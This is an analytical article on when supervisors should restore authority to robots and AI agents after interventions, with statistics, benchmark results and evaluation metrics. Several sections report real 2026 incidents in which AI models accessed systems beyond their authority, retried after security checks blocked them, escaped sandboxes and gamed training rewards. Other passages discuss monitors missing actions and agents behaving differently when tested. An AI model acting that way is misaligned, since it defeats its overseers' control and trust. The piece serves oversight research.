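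In this account, a person can give control back because they have seen evidence that the automation has recovered or because they have lost confidence in themselves. A driver who has just spent 40 seconds wandering about the lane could hand control back out of lost confidence, even though the automation still has the fault that made the takeover necessary. A confident driver could keep control even when the automation is working properly. The plant's operators had time to try both modes and compare them, but a driver who has just avoided a stationary lorry has seen one failure and may not meet another such lorry for months.

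## What an agent must show before its authority is restored

After a near miss, a driver has little evidence for judging the automation fairly. The automation has not driven since it failed, and when it drives again it may not encounter another stationary lorry. Supervisors of robots and AI software agents have the same problem, and some deliberately produce the missing evidence.

### Why evidence about the agent runs out

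Suppose a supervisor lets an agent make three attempts at a task, then gives control to whichever of the agent and the fallback it expects to do better. The fallback succeeds 70% of the time. To avoid extreme conclusions from so few attempts, the supervisor adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the agent's record. An agent with two successes in three attempts then has an estimated success rate of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60%, so the fallback gets control. The agent makes no further attempts, so its estimate stays at 60%. An agent whose true success rate is 90% has a 27% chance of failing at least once in three attempts, so this supervisor would permanently exclude more than a quarter of such agents, even though they are better than the fallback.

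Repairing the agent makes its old record even less useful, because the record describes the agent before the repair. While the fallback is in control, the agent can provide some evidence by proposing actions in the background, as in AutoIntervene, or by retraining in simulation, as in Neural Simplex. But the agent doesn't have to deal with the real results of its own actions in either case.

Constant assistance causes the opposite error, because it makes the agent look better than it is. If the agent succeeds alone with probability p, and assistance rescues a share r of the other attempts, the share of successes in the record is:

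p + (1 − p)r

With r = 0.9, an agent that succeeds alone 60% of the time has a recorded success rate of 96%. If a fault then cuts its unassisted success rate to 40%, the recorded rate falls only to 94%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, a supervisor that looks only at results would need about 1,900 attempts before the fault and 1,900 after it. Without assistance, about 95 before and 95 after would be enough.

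Counting the rescues helps, since they would rise from 36% to 54% of attempts. But a cautious supervisor intervenes before the outcome is certain, so some rescued attempts would have succeeded anyway, and nobody finds out which ones.

### Unassisted windows in UniIntervene++

*UniIntervene++*, released in October 2026, deals with this problem by regularly making the robot work without help. It trains a robot's policy by reinforcement learning on a real arm, and a learned scheduler chooses between three modes of control:

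- The policy being trained acts for a limited number of steps.
- Trajectory correction steers the gripper towards a point on a recorded successful run.
- CodePolicy, a program written for the task, moves the arm and the gripper according to the estimated positions of the objects.

Each mode is an option, a controller that keeps control for several time steps and has its own rules for starting and stopping. The scheduler chooses again when the option ends, so its problem is a semi-Markov decision process, in which decisions can last for different lengths of time. Some options may be unavailable. For example, trajectory correction requires a point it can reach, and CodePolicy requires a feasible plan. A human can take over at any time for safety, but the scheduler can't choose the human as an option.

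For an option that lasts k steps, the scheduler receives:

R = discounted task reward − c_call − c_dur × min(k/K, 1)

The charge c_call applies to each use of trajectory correction or CodePolicy, and each has its own price. It is zero when the policy acts. The charge c_dur applies to all three options and discourages long ones, up to a length of K. The scheduler then learns the value of an option from:

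Q(x, option) ≈ R + γᵏ Q(x′, best available next option)

Here x contains features of the camera image and a summary of the most recent options, including how long each lasted and what forces the robot sensed. The factor γᵏ accounts for the time an option takes. With γ = 0.99, it discounts the future by about 10% after 10 steps and about 39% after 50.

The policy regains control when letting it act has the highest value of the scheduler's options. Suppose CodePolicy succeeds 95% of the time from some position, success is worth 1 and each call to CodePolicy carries a penalty of 0.1. Ignoring the time penalty, the policy gets control once its own chance of success exceeds 85%, even if it is still worse than CodePolicy. By setting the call penalty, the designer decides how much success to give up for more autonomy. Unlike the switching cost in Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' scheme, this penalty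 applies again if the scheduler chooses the same assistance twice in a row, and returning control to the policy carries no penalty.

The scheduler's estimates could still trap the policy. If CodePolicy works well early in training, the scheduler may keep choosing it while the policy gets better unnoticed. So at intervals the system sets aside a probe window of B steps, during which only the policy may act. The policy passes if:

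progress ≥ η × the demonstration's progress, and largest deviation ≤ the allowed deviation

Progress means distance along the path of a successful demonstration, so moving in an irrelevant direction doesn't count. If the demonstration moved 20 centimetres in that stretch and η is 0.8, the robot has to advance at least 16 centimetres. Where the demonstration hardly moved, the robot only has to stay close to it. Completing the task also counts as a pass.

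After a set number of consecutive passes, B increases. If the robot strays too far from the path or causes a safety interruption, B decreases. Other failures, such as stalled progress, only reset the count of passes. A human takeover ends the window early. The passes and failures do not affect the scheduler's reward, but the scheduler learns from what the policy achieved during the window.

A pass shows that the robot can follow a path, which may not be enough to complete the task. In one run with the rival method AutoSERL, the gripper closed without grasping a ring, and the robot returned to the demonstrated path and continued without the ring. Under the published conditions, a policy that did the same in a probe window could pass, because the test measures the gripper's position, not what it holds. The test could also fail a policy that found a better route than the demonstrated one.

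The researchers tested the system on five tasks with one robot arm: transferring a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. Training took 29 to 131 minutes per task.

| Method | Source of corrections | Average success | Steps under human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIL-SERL | Human operator | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | Guidance from one demonstration | 73.67% | 14.29% |
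| UniIntervene | Recovery policy trained beforehand | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | Options chosen by the learned scheduler | 89.67% | 0.77% |

With 60 test episodes per task, the 6-point gain in success means 269 successes in 300 instead of 251. If the episodes are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 0.6 to 11.4 points, so the gain is probably real but could be small. The episodes also don't show how much the result would vary across repeated training runs. On the whiteboard task, UniIntervene had a slightly higher success rate, 90% against 86.67%.

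Human control fell much more, but a human or automation, rather than the policy, still controlled the robot for 56.04% of training steps on average, and nearly all of that control was automated. Human effort fell because the researchers had written a program for each task and recorded demonstrations, and the table doesn't include that work.

Control returned to the policy as it improved. On the ring task, the policy's success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33% during training, while its share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%.

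The experiments do not isolate the effect of the probe windows, because every version with a scheduler used them. A scheduler that chose options at random with fixed probabilities succeeded 75% of the time on the ring task and 80% on the towel task, versus 88.33% and 85% for the learned scheduler. The random scheduler also chose the policy 30% of the time, which would have produced evidence about the policy even without probes. A version without CodePolicy never succeeded at either task, so the assistance mattered more than the rule for returning control.

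### Restoring authority one level at a time

A probe gives the agent either full control or none. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2020) describes systems with levels in between. A robot might have to leave an action to a person, ask for approval before acting, act while a person watches, or act unsupervised. The system learns from the person's approvals, rejections and overrides which level works best in each situation, taking into account the burden on the person. A delivery robot that keeps misjudging heavy doors can lose permission to open them and still be allowed to drive down the corridor.

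The approval level produces evidence at little risk, since a person can reject a bad proposal before it does any harm. Suppose carrying out a bad action is 50 times as bad as asking for approval. The robot should then stop asking once the chance of a bad action falls below 1/50, or 2%. If the system again adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, its estimate of that chance after n proposals, all approved, is 1/(n + 2), so the robot needs 49 approvals. If one of the n proposals was rejected, the estimate is 2/(n + 2), and the robot needs 99 proposals.

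Basich and colleagues give conditions under which such a system settles on the best level of autonomy for each situation, and tested the approach in delivery and driving tasks. But the system learns from feedback what the person allows, which matches what is safe only if the person is paying attention. If the person notices only half of the bad proposals, a robot that makes them 4% of the time appears to make them 2% of the time, and it gains autonomy too early.

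### How many trials without a violation are enough

Forty-nine approvals may be enough to decide whether a robot should ask about doors, but an agent that has caused serious harm needs a stricter test. Suppose the supervisor puts the agent on probation, and restores its authority only if it completes n trials without a violation. If the agent's violation rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is:

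(1 − p)ⁿ

At a rate of 1%, the chance of 299 clean trials in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%. With 298 trials, it is still just above 5%. So 299 clean trials support a violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For small rates, the number required is about 3/p:

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

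A 1% limit on violations can be far too lenient for an agent that works quickly. A coding agent that completes a thousand tasks a day could stay under that limit and still commit nearly ten violations a day.

Good agents can also fail the test. An agent with a violation rate of 0.1% completes 299 clean trials only 74% of the time. The supervisor could allow a single violation, but it would then need 473 trials for the same confidence. The supervisor can't let an agent repeat the 299 trials until it passes, because an agent with a 1% violation rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

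The share of passing agents that are safe also depends on how many unsafe ones take the test, so it can be below 95% even when the test gives 95% confidence. If nine in ten agents still have their fault and a violation rate of 1%, and the rest have recovered and have a rate of 0.1%, about 38% of those that pass still have the fault. After a serious violation, the supervisor has reason to expect a fault, so it should ask for more evidence than it would from a new agent.

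UniIntervene++ lengthens its probe windows on much weaker evidence. If it required three consecutive passes, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 63%. That is reasonable for a robot folding a towel, because the next window is only slightly longer and one bad deviation shortens it again. A supervisor needs strong evidence when it restores a lot of authority at once, or when it might not be able to withdraw that authority later.

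The calculation fails if the trials are unlike the real task. An automated car that can't recognise stationary lorries could drive 299 times down an empty motorway without a violation, so the trials have to be encounters with stationary lorries. If the car meets one a month in its own lane, 299 encounters take about 25 years, so its engineers need a test track or simulated scenes, which may differ from the road in ways that matter. The encounters also have to differ from one another. If the engineers run ten scenes 30 times each, and the car does the same thing every time it meets a given scene, they have only ten independent trials, which support only the claim that the violation rate is below 26%.

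The results also apply only to the version of the agent that took the test. Retraining may remove one fault and add another, so a clean record from before the retraining is no longer good evidence. Even a software update unrelated to lorries could change how the car responds to them.

More trials do not help if the agent behaves differently during tests. A driver who knows that a camera is recording may watch the road perfectly for 299 journeys, but not when it is off. An AI agent could notice signs that a test is artificial, and an agent that mistakes a real situation for a simulation may do harm because it expects none. The supervisor can make the tests more realistic, or keep monitoring after restoring authority, when the agent has less reason to think it is being tested.

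### Four pauses by AI companies in 2026

Two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, withdrew authority from their own models several times in 2026 and later restored most of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to block outside access. It was instructed to post some results only on the messaging service Slack, but it published them on the code-sharing site GitHub. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' privately submitted solutions and kept trying after a security check blocked its first attempt.

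In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this as one reason for the pause that followed. The other reason was early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the attack, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The pause was therefore a response both to a violation and to an increase in the harm a future one could do.

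On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the public internet and a chatbot there, although it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case assumed this could not happen undetected.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking evaluations. Anthropic had removed some safeguards for the tests, and a contractor's environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. In a fourth incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions.

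| Pause | What stopped | Condition for resuming | What resumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, internal model | Staff access to the model | No advance condition given; OpenAI tested new safeguards first | Limited access, some weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI, after Hugging Face | Code execution and internet tools in research; reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks; the largest planned training run | New security requirements for each workload; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Workloads one by one; the largest run on 28 August |
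| OpenAI, September | The affected run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break the defences | Training and internal use on 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking evaluations, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk training environments | New safeguards; manual review or a better monitor for some environments | Evaluations and most training by 31 August |

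OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date for the largest training run and notes that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Restoring authority in parts, as both companies did, lets a supervisor return low-risk work early, but "resumed" can then mean anything from one workload to nearly all of them.

### Better supervision or a better agent

Much of what the companies added improves supervision rather than the agent itself. For the internal model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions, and gave staff a clearer view of what the model was doing. After the Hugging Face attack, the company strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. When the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.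 The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

As with an automatic backup controller, reliable supervision can justify returning control to an agent that has not recovered. But this requires evidence that the monitor works, and the published results are limited. Before restoring access to the internal model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. Because the model behaves partly at random, some replays may not have produced the bad action.

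One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried and failed to connect to computing resources that belonged to other employees. Neither violation caused a failure, and it is reasonable to call their consequences minor. They are less reassuring as evidence about the agent, because a time-out doesn't show whether the model would issue the same command again.

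The companies also worked on the agents themselves. OpenAI found that the internal model became worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. OpenAI reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests when it ran without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests. Twenty tests without an attempt would support a rate below 14%, and it would take 299 to support a rate below 1%. The tests also resembled a known incident, so they are better evidence against a repeat of it than against a new kind of violation.

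Anthropic went further in looking for the cause. It suspected that its models had learned bad habits from training tasks that rewarded cheating, so it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its assigned task, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This result supports its suspicion, but Anthropic doesn't believe that rewarding cheating was the only cause. When it restarted its evaluations, it restored the models' authority with better containment, but it had still not established whether the models in the incidents had realised that the systems they entered were real.

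A company can also restore an earlier version of the agent. When Anthropic noticed in February that a model in training was gaming its rewards, it discarded three days of training and continued from a version that had not yet learned to do this. It also changed the training tasks, because the model could otherwise have learned the same behaviour again. Restoring an earlier version works only if the supervisor knows roughly when the fault appeared.

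OpenAI's September pause shows why closing the known gap was not enough. The company had teams of AI agents attack its defences. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these before it restarted training, but it would have missed them if it had tested only the gap from 20 September. The company concluded cautiously that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more difficult route could still exist, as could one that the monitors would notice only after an agent had used it.

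### Who decides that the evidence is enough

In all four cases, the company that wanted to resume work also decided whether it could. That company knows its systems best, but it also bears the cost of waiting. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public during the August pause. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its report. It did pause some of its training environments that summer, so the two companies differed less in practice than its statement suggests.

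Staff can misjudge the evidence even without commercial pressure. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and required each repaired environment to be recertified before use. Its checks flagged more than 10% of the environments. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

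Outside checks have been partial so far. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in its internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

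In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions and whether monitoring would detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. As described, none of these agreements lets an assessor veto a restart.

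By the end of November 2026, neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI was training its most advanced models without internet access and had introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, and that all requests to the models stop if Control Room itself fails. That default is sound because it prevents a Control Room failure from leaving an agent in control.

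In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. Releases this close together leave little time for probation, since each version needs its own trials. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed a stage of training and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Employees of both companies said that some unreleased models were harder to control than earlier ones.

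### When the product asks the user

Users of these agents make a smaller version of the same decision. If the monitor for Astra suspects an unauthorised action, it can pause the task, and users of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may then have to review the action before the agent continues, which is a manual handback. When a program calls the model directly through OpenAI's API, the task stops, according to OpenAI. This is a permanent takeover, at least for that task, which makes sense when there may be nobody present to ask.

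Asking the user works best when the doubt is about the situation rather than the agent. A user who told an agent to delete a folder knows that the deletion is legitimate, but the monitor may lack that information. Users are much less able to judge whether the agent has a fault. They usually want the task finished, and they see only one session, while the company can compare thousands. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes pause legitimate work, and a user who has approved ten harmless actions in a row may approve the eleventh without reading it.

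An agent's response to a refusal is also evidence. OpenAI tested this with tasks that begin just after an automatic reviewer has rejected one of the agent's actions. The agent passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it tries a similar command or tries to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. OpenAI's test is one of the few published tests of how an agent behaves just after losing some of its authority. A product could collect the same evidence from every real refusal. If the agent proposes nearly the same action again, the user has a good reason to end the session instead of approving the action.

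## Weighing interventions, performance and safety together

A user who ends a coding session at the first refused action will have few violations and little finished work, while one who approves everything will probably have more of both. Judging which user supervises better requires measuring violations, finished work and effort, and deciding how much of one is worth giving up for another.

### What each measure leaves out

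Six kinds of measure are common in this field, and a poor system can score well on any of them:

| Measure | Definition | How a poor system can score well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations per hour | Crossings of a limit, divided by hours of operation | The limit is loose, or the agent rarely has control |
| Failures per hour | Harmful events, divided by hours of operation | The test is too short for a rare harm to happen |
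| Interventions per episode | Takeovers, divided by runs | Runs end early in crashes |
| Share of time under the fallback | Fallback's time, divided by total time | The trigger misses hazards, or handback comes too soon |
| Task success | Runs that reach the goal, divided by all runs | The fallback rescues the agent, or slow runs count in full |
| Human effort | Time people spend operating or watching | Agents that need help don't get it |

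Fuchs and colleagues warn that a low number of interventions per episode looks like better performance, even if crashes caused it by cutting episodes short. They expected this in their baselines where the impaired human drove alone or a random manager chose the driver.

An invented case shows how large the effect can be. Two teams each need one intervention per 20 seconds of driving, and a full run takes 60 seconds. The first team finishes all of its 100 runs with 300 interventions, or 3 per run. The second crashes after 10 seconds in 80 runs and finishes the other 20. It drives for only 2,000 seconds in total and needs 100 interventions, or 1 per run, so it appears to need a third as much help. Both teams need the same number of interventions per minute, but the second needs 5 per finished run, compared with 3 for the first. Even the rate per minute may understate how much help the second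 team needs, since it usually crashes before it reaches the later hazards.

Failures per hour is the measure closest to what a supervisor cares about, but ruling out rare failures takes a long test, as it does when an agent is on probation.

Success rates don't measure how long a task takes. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, retrained laboratory robots partly on recordings of people correcting the robots' mistakes. After the first round, the robots succeeded more often but took longer, because they still made mistakes and had learned to recover from them. On a task that involved putting a beaker in a refrigerator, successful completions rose from 10 per hour to 19 after the first round and 42 after the second, when the robots made fewer mistakes.

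Another reported measure is how much of the task a robot had completed when it failed. On one task, loading a laboratory instrument, the final policy succeeded in at least 90% of runs but scored only 20% on this measure, because nearly all its failures happened at the first difficult step, opening the lid. It would have scored higher if it had become worse at the later steps.

For the share of time, *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (2026), written for field tests of lunar and planetary robots, uses an autonomy ratio:

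autonomy ratio = 1 − t_IE / (t_IE + t_NT)

Here t_IE is the time an operator spends on each interaction and t_NT is the time the robot then stays productive without help. If 2 minutes of help lead to 12 productive minutes, the ratio is 86%. But if the operator gives control back instantly, the ratio is 100%, however soon the robot needs help again. The framework also measures the share of mission time spent in unexpected manual control, which separates rescues from planned manual work.

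Dividing the work done by the number of requests for help has a similar weakness. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) measures the area a robot explores per alert, but cautions that this doesn't give the causal effect of an alert. A robot that explores well alone and sends one useless alert would score highly. The study therefore also measures how much new area the robot covers in the 10 seconds after each alert, and asks operators to rate their workload.

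### Three waiting times compared

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent earns 1 unit of reward per minute, its fallback earns 0.4, and the switching caused by each violation subtracts 1 unit. If the supervisor returns control immediately, the next violation comes 4 minutes after handback. If the supervisor waits 2 minutes, it comes 12 minutes after handback, and if the supervisor waits 10 minutes, it comes 15 minutes after.

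With a wait of w minutes and m minutes from handback to the next violation, one cycle lasts w + m minutes, and:

reward per minute = (0.4w + m − 1) / (w + m)

For the 2-minute wait, the fallback earns 0.8, the agent earns 12 and the switch costs 1, so the cycle brings in 11.8 units over 14 minutes. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Wait (min) | Cycle (min) | Reward per cycle | Reward per minute | Violations per hour | Time under fallback |
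| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 15 | 0% |
| 2 | 14 | 11.8 | 0.84 | 4.3 | 14% |
| 10 | 25 | 18 | 0.72 | 2.4 | 40% |

Returning control at once is worse than waiting 2 minutes on both reward and violations, so nobody has to weigh one against the other to reject it. It would still win on autonomy ratio. The choice between 2 and 10 minutes does depend on how bad a violation is. If each one carries an expected harm of h units, the two waits are equally good when:

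(11.8 − h) / 14 = (18 − h) / 25

Multiplying out gives 295 − 25h = 252 − 14h, so h = 43/11, or about 3.9. The 10-minute wait is better when h is above this value. If one violation in a hundred leads to a failure, an expected harm of 3.9 per violation means that each failure does 390 units of harm, equal to six and a half hours of the agent's work.

The supervisor could also leave the fallback in control permanently. If the fallback never commits a violation, this earns 0.4 per minute, which beats the 10-minute wait when (18 − h)/25 is less than 0.4, or h is greater than 8. So the 10-minute wait is the best choice only for harms between 3.9 and 8.

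Violations fall from 4.3 to 2.4 per hour partly because the longer wait gives the agent less time in control. Per hour of the agent's own control, the rate falls from 60/12 = 5 to 60/15 = 4, a 20% reduction.

The least certain number is probably the time to the next violation. If it were 20 minutes instead of 15 after a 10-minute wait, the cycle would last 30 minutes and yield 23 units, and the longer wait would be better at h = 2 and above. Telling 15 minutes from 20 takes a lot of data. If the intervals are exponentially distributed, an average of 15 minutes over ten intervals is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 9 to 31 minutes. At 31 minutes, the 10-minute wait would be better than the 2-minute one for any harm above 0.3. At 9 minutes, it would never be the best choice, because as harm increased, permanent fallback control would become better than the 2-minute wait before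 the 10-minute wait did.

### A price, a cap or a budget

A designer can balance performance and safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation, as Fuchs and colleagues do for their manager. But in a weighted sum, enough reward can outweigh any number of violations. Suppose the supervisor subtracts 5 units per violation, which favours the 10-minute wait over the 2-minute wait. If the work then becomes twice as valuable and nothing else changes, the penalty at which the two waits break even rises from 3.9 to 8.8. The supervisor would switch to the 2-minute wait and accept 79% more violations, although each does as much harm as before.

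A cap on violations avoids this. With a limit of 3 per hour, only the 10-minute wait qualifies among the three, whatever the work is worth. But a plain cap treats a car that comes within 9.9 metres of another the same as one that comes within 1 metre, and a cap on the average allows several violations close together. A cap also doesn't show how much work the supervisor gives up to meet it.

The third option is to budget interventions, which protects the people who have to respond. ThriftyDAgger budgets requests as a substitute for limiting the operator's total burden, which is hard to optimise directly. Hoque and colleagues note that this substitute works only when changing control takes much longer than the intervention itself.

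A budget is risky near a hazard because hazards can still occur after the budget is used up. If the supervisor has used all its interventions for the hour and the car closes on another lorry, it must either exceed the budget or let the car continue. Budgets and caps can also conflict. If the fallback is a person who can spend at most 20% of their time in control, the 10-minute wait exceeds that budget, and no wait in the table meets both the budget and the cap of 3 violations per hour.

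### How a cap becomes a penalty

The standard way to solve a problem with a cap is to turn the cap into a price. Let r be the reward per hour, v the violations per hour and k the cap. The supervisor maximises:

r − λ(v − k)

The multiplier λ is the weight on each violation. The term λk is the same for every wait, so dropping it doesn't affect the choice of wait and leaves a weighted sum. A learning algorithm can find λ by raising it when violations exceed the cap and lowering it when they fall below the cap.

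In the example, waiting 10 minutes instead of 2 reduces reward by 7.4 units per hour and avoids 1.9 violations. That is 3.9 units per violation avoided, the same break-even point as before. A cap of 3 violations per hour therefore corresponds to a penalty between 3.9 and 8 units per violation, and a designer who thinks a violation does much less harm than that has set the cap too low.

A cap on violations can also select an option that no penalty per violation would. Suppose a 7-minute wait gives 13 minutes until the next violation. It earns 0.74 per minute with 3 violations per hour, so it meets the cap and earns more than the 10-minute wait. But the 10-minute wait is better at any penalty above 2, and the 2-minute wait is better at any penalty below 4.8, so a weighted sum never chooses 7 minutes. If the supervisor can mix rules, the 7-minute wait is no longer the best choice under the cap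 either. Using the 2-minute wait for 32% of the time and the 10-minute wait for the rest also gives 3 violations per hour, and it earns 0.76 per minute.

An algorithm with a cap may still exceed it. Daneshmand and colleagues compared SafeExplorer with two standard methods that learn under a cap, each set at 0.05 falls per episode. Both standard methods met the cap on HalfCheetah, where staying upright is easy, but exceeded it on the two harder robots. On the Go1 robot dog, one of them, constrained policy optimisation, ended at 0.96 falls per episode. The robot fell about 37,400 times during training, compared with 17,500 under an ordinary method with no cap.

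### Return on human effort

When a few people look after many robots, human time is often the scarcest resource. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a measure called return on human effort. For N robots and M people:

return = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The test used 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, which were trained networks rather than people. At each step, software decided which robots got help. The best rule prioritized robots that had failed and needed a reset, then those most uncertain about what to do, then those most at risk of failing. For an initial period, it ignored the failed robots so that the supervisors could spend their time teaching. It achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives.

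A fleet that completes few tasks can still score high on this ratio if it uses little human time, because the denominator is then small. In an invented example, two fleets each have 100 robots and 10 people, and human time is measured in hundreds of steps, as in the experiments. The first fleet completes 800 tasks with 20,000 steps of help, for a return of 0.1 × 800/201 = 0.40. The second completes 20 tasks with 100 steps of help, for a return of 0.1 × 20/2 = 1. The second fleet does a fortieth of the work but scores 2.5 times as high. If human time is measured in single steps, the second fleet scores 5 times as high, because the 1 added to human time in the denominator matters less.

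Something similar happened in the experiments. On a task where a robot hand turns a cube, a rule based only on uncertainty had a much higher return early on than the full rule but completed very few tasks. Hoque and colleagues attribute the high return to the rule's extremely small use of human time. In two walking tasks, 10 supervisors gave the highest return even though 25 or 50 got more done. An operator with urgent work might reasonably prefer a larger team.

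The measure also leaves out safety unless the reward includes it. On the cube task, the rule with the best return led to more drops than some other rules. Hoque and colleagues suggest that resetting failed robots quickly gave them more chances to fail. Counting drops alone would also be misleading. In a later test without teaching, robots trained only on old recordings dropped the cube 523 times, compared with 2,344 times for those trained under the best rule. But they completed only 70 tasks, compared with 6,033, so they had 7.5 drops per completed task while the others had 0.39.

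That test also showed that a good return during training doesn't guarantee the best-performing robots afterwards. Robots that had received help at random, using about the same total human time, completed 7,360 tasks.

Hoque and colleagues also varied the minimum length of an intervention, which resembles the choice between three waits. A minimum of 5 steps gave a better return than 1 step or 20 or more. They explain that very short interventions gave control back too soon and long ones continued after the robot no longer needed help. With very long interventions, the robots failed less often but stood idle for longer, because the supervisors were busy elsewhere. A robot waiting for a reset can't fail again, so part of the apparent gain in safety came from robots standing idle.

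The best length would probably be greater with real operators, because the experiments left out the time people take to move between robots.

*IIFL* (2023) kept this measure but dropped the assumption that all supervisors act alike. Zhai and colleagues define human efficiency more broadly, as the improvement in success and completed tasks per unit of human labour and time. In their laboratory, two people supervise twelve real robots. One takes over robots remotely from a virtual-reality station, while the other walks the floor, decides which robots need help and resets the scenes.

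To test their software for selecting useful parts of the robots' own runs, they compared training with and without it, using the same number of human recovery demonstrations. They report that it multiplied the gain in success by 1.5 to 3 and the gain in completed tasks per hour by 1.2 to 3.4. Matching the demonstrations makes this a fairer comparison than the raw ratio, because neither method can score better just by using very little human help. But these multipliers don't show how large the gains were, since a threefold gain could mean 30 percentage points instead of 10, or 3 instead of 1. Counting demonstrations also leaves out the floor operator's watching and resetting, and the weeks or months it can take to train a skilled remote operator.

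### Why results from different studies can't be ranked

Two studies that both report "interventions per run" may be counting different events. The trigger might be a 10-metre gap in one and an unfamiliar camera image in the other, and halving either threshold would change the count even if the agent stayed the same. For this reason, Daneshmand and colleagues relate each result to the size of the region in which the agent could act.

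Definitions of success vary just as much. Zhai and colleagues count a dropped beaker as a failure even if the robot picks it up and finishes, whereas a study that checked only the final position would count it as a success. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, recovery time mainly reflects how well the help worked in the simulation, where the user's response time is fixed, but in the study with people it also includes how long they took to respond.

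The ranking of two methods can change within one study, depending on the target reward. On HalfCheetah, Daneshmand and colleagues counted falls before each method reached a given reward. At the lowest target, 2,400, a method with a cap reached it in all ten training runs after one fall, while SafeExplorer reached it in nine, after eight falls. At targets of 2,850 and above, no method succeeded in more runs and with fewer falls than SafeExplorer. Results also depend on whether the falls from training the fallback are counted. If they are, and are all attributed to a single use of it, the 43-fold reduction on Ant becomes 2-fold, and the 255-fold reduction on HalfCheetah becomes 21-fold.

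A common test would therefore need the same hazards, limits and fallback for every handback rule, and the results of the agent alone and the fallback alone for comparison. For each run, it would have to record:

- who had control at every moment, and why it changed;
- every hazard the agent met, including those it handled without help;
- each violation, how severe it was, and whether a failure followed;
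- the work completed, and who completed it;
- the time people spent watching, taking over, acting and waiting;
- the time from each handback to the next violation or the end of the run.

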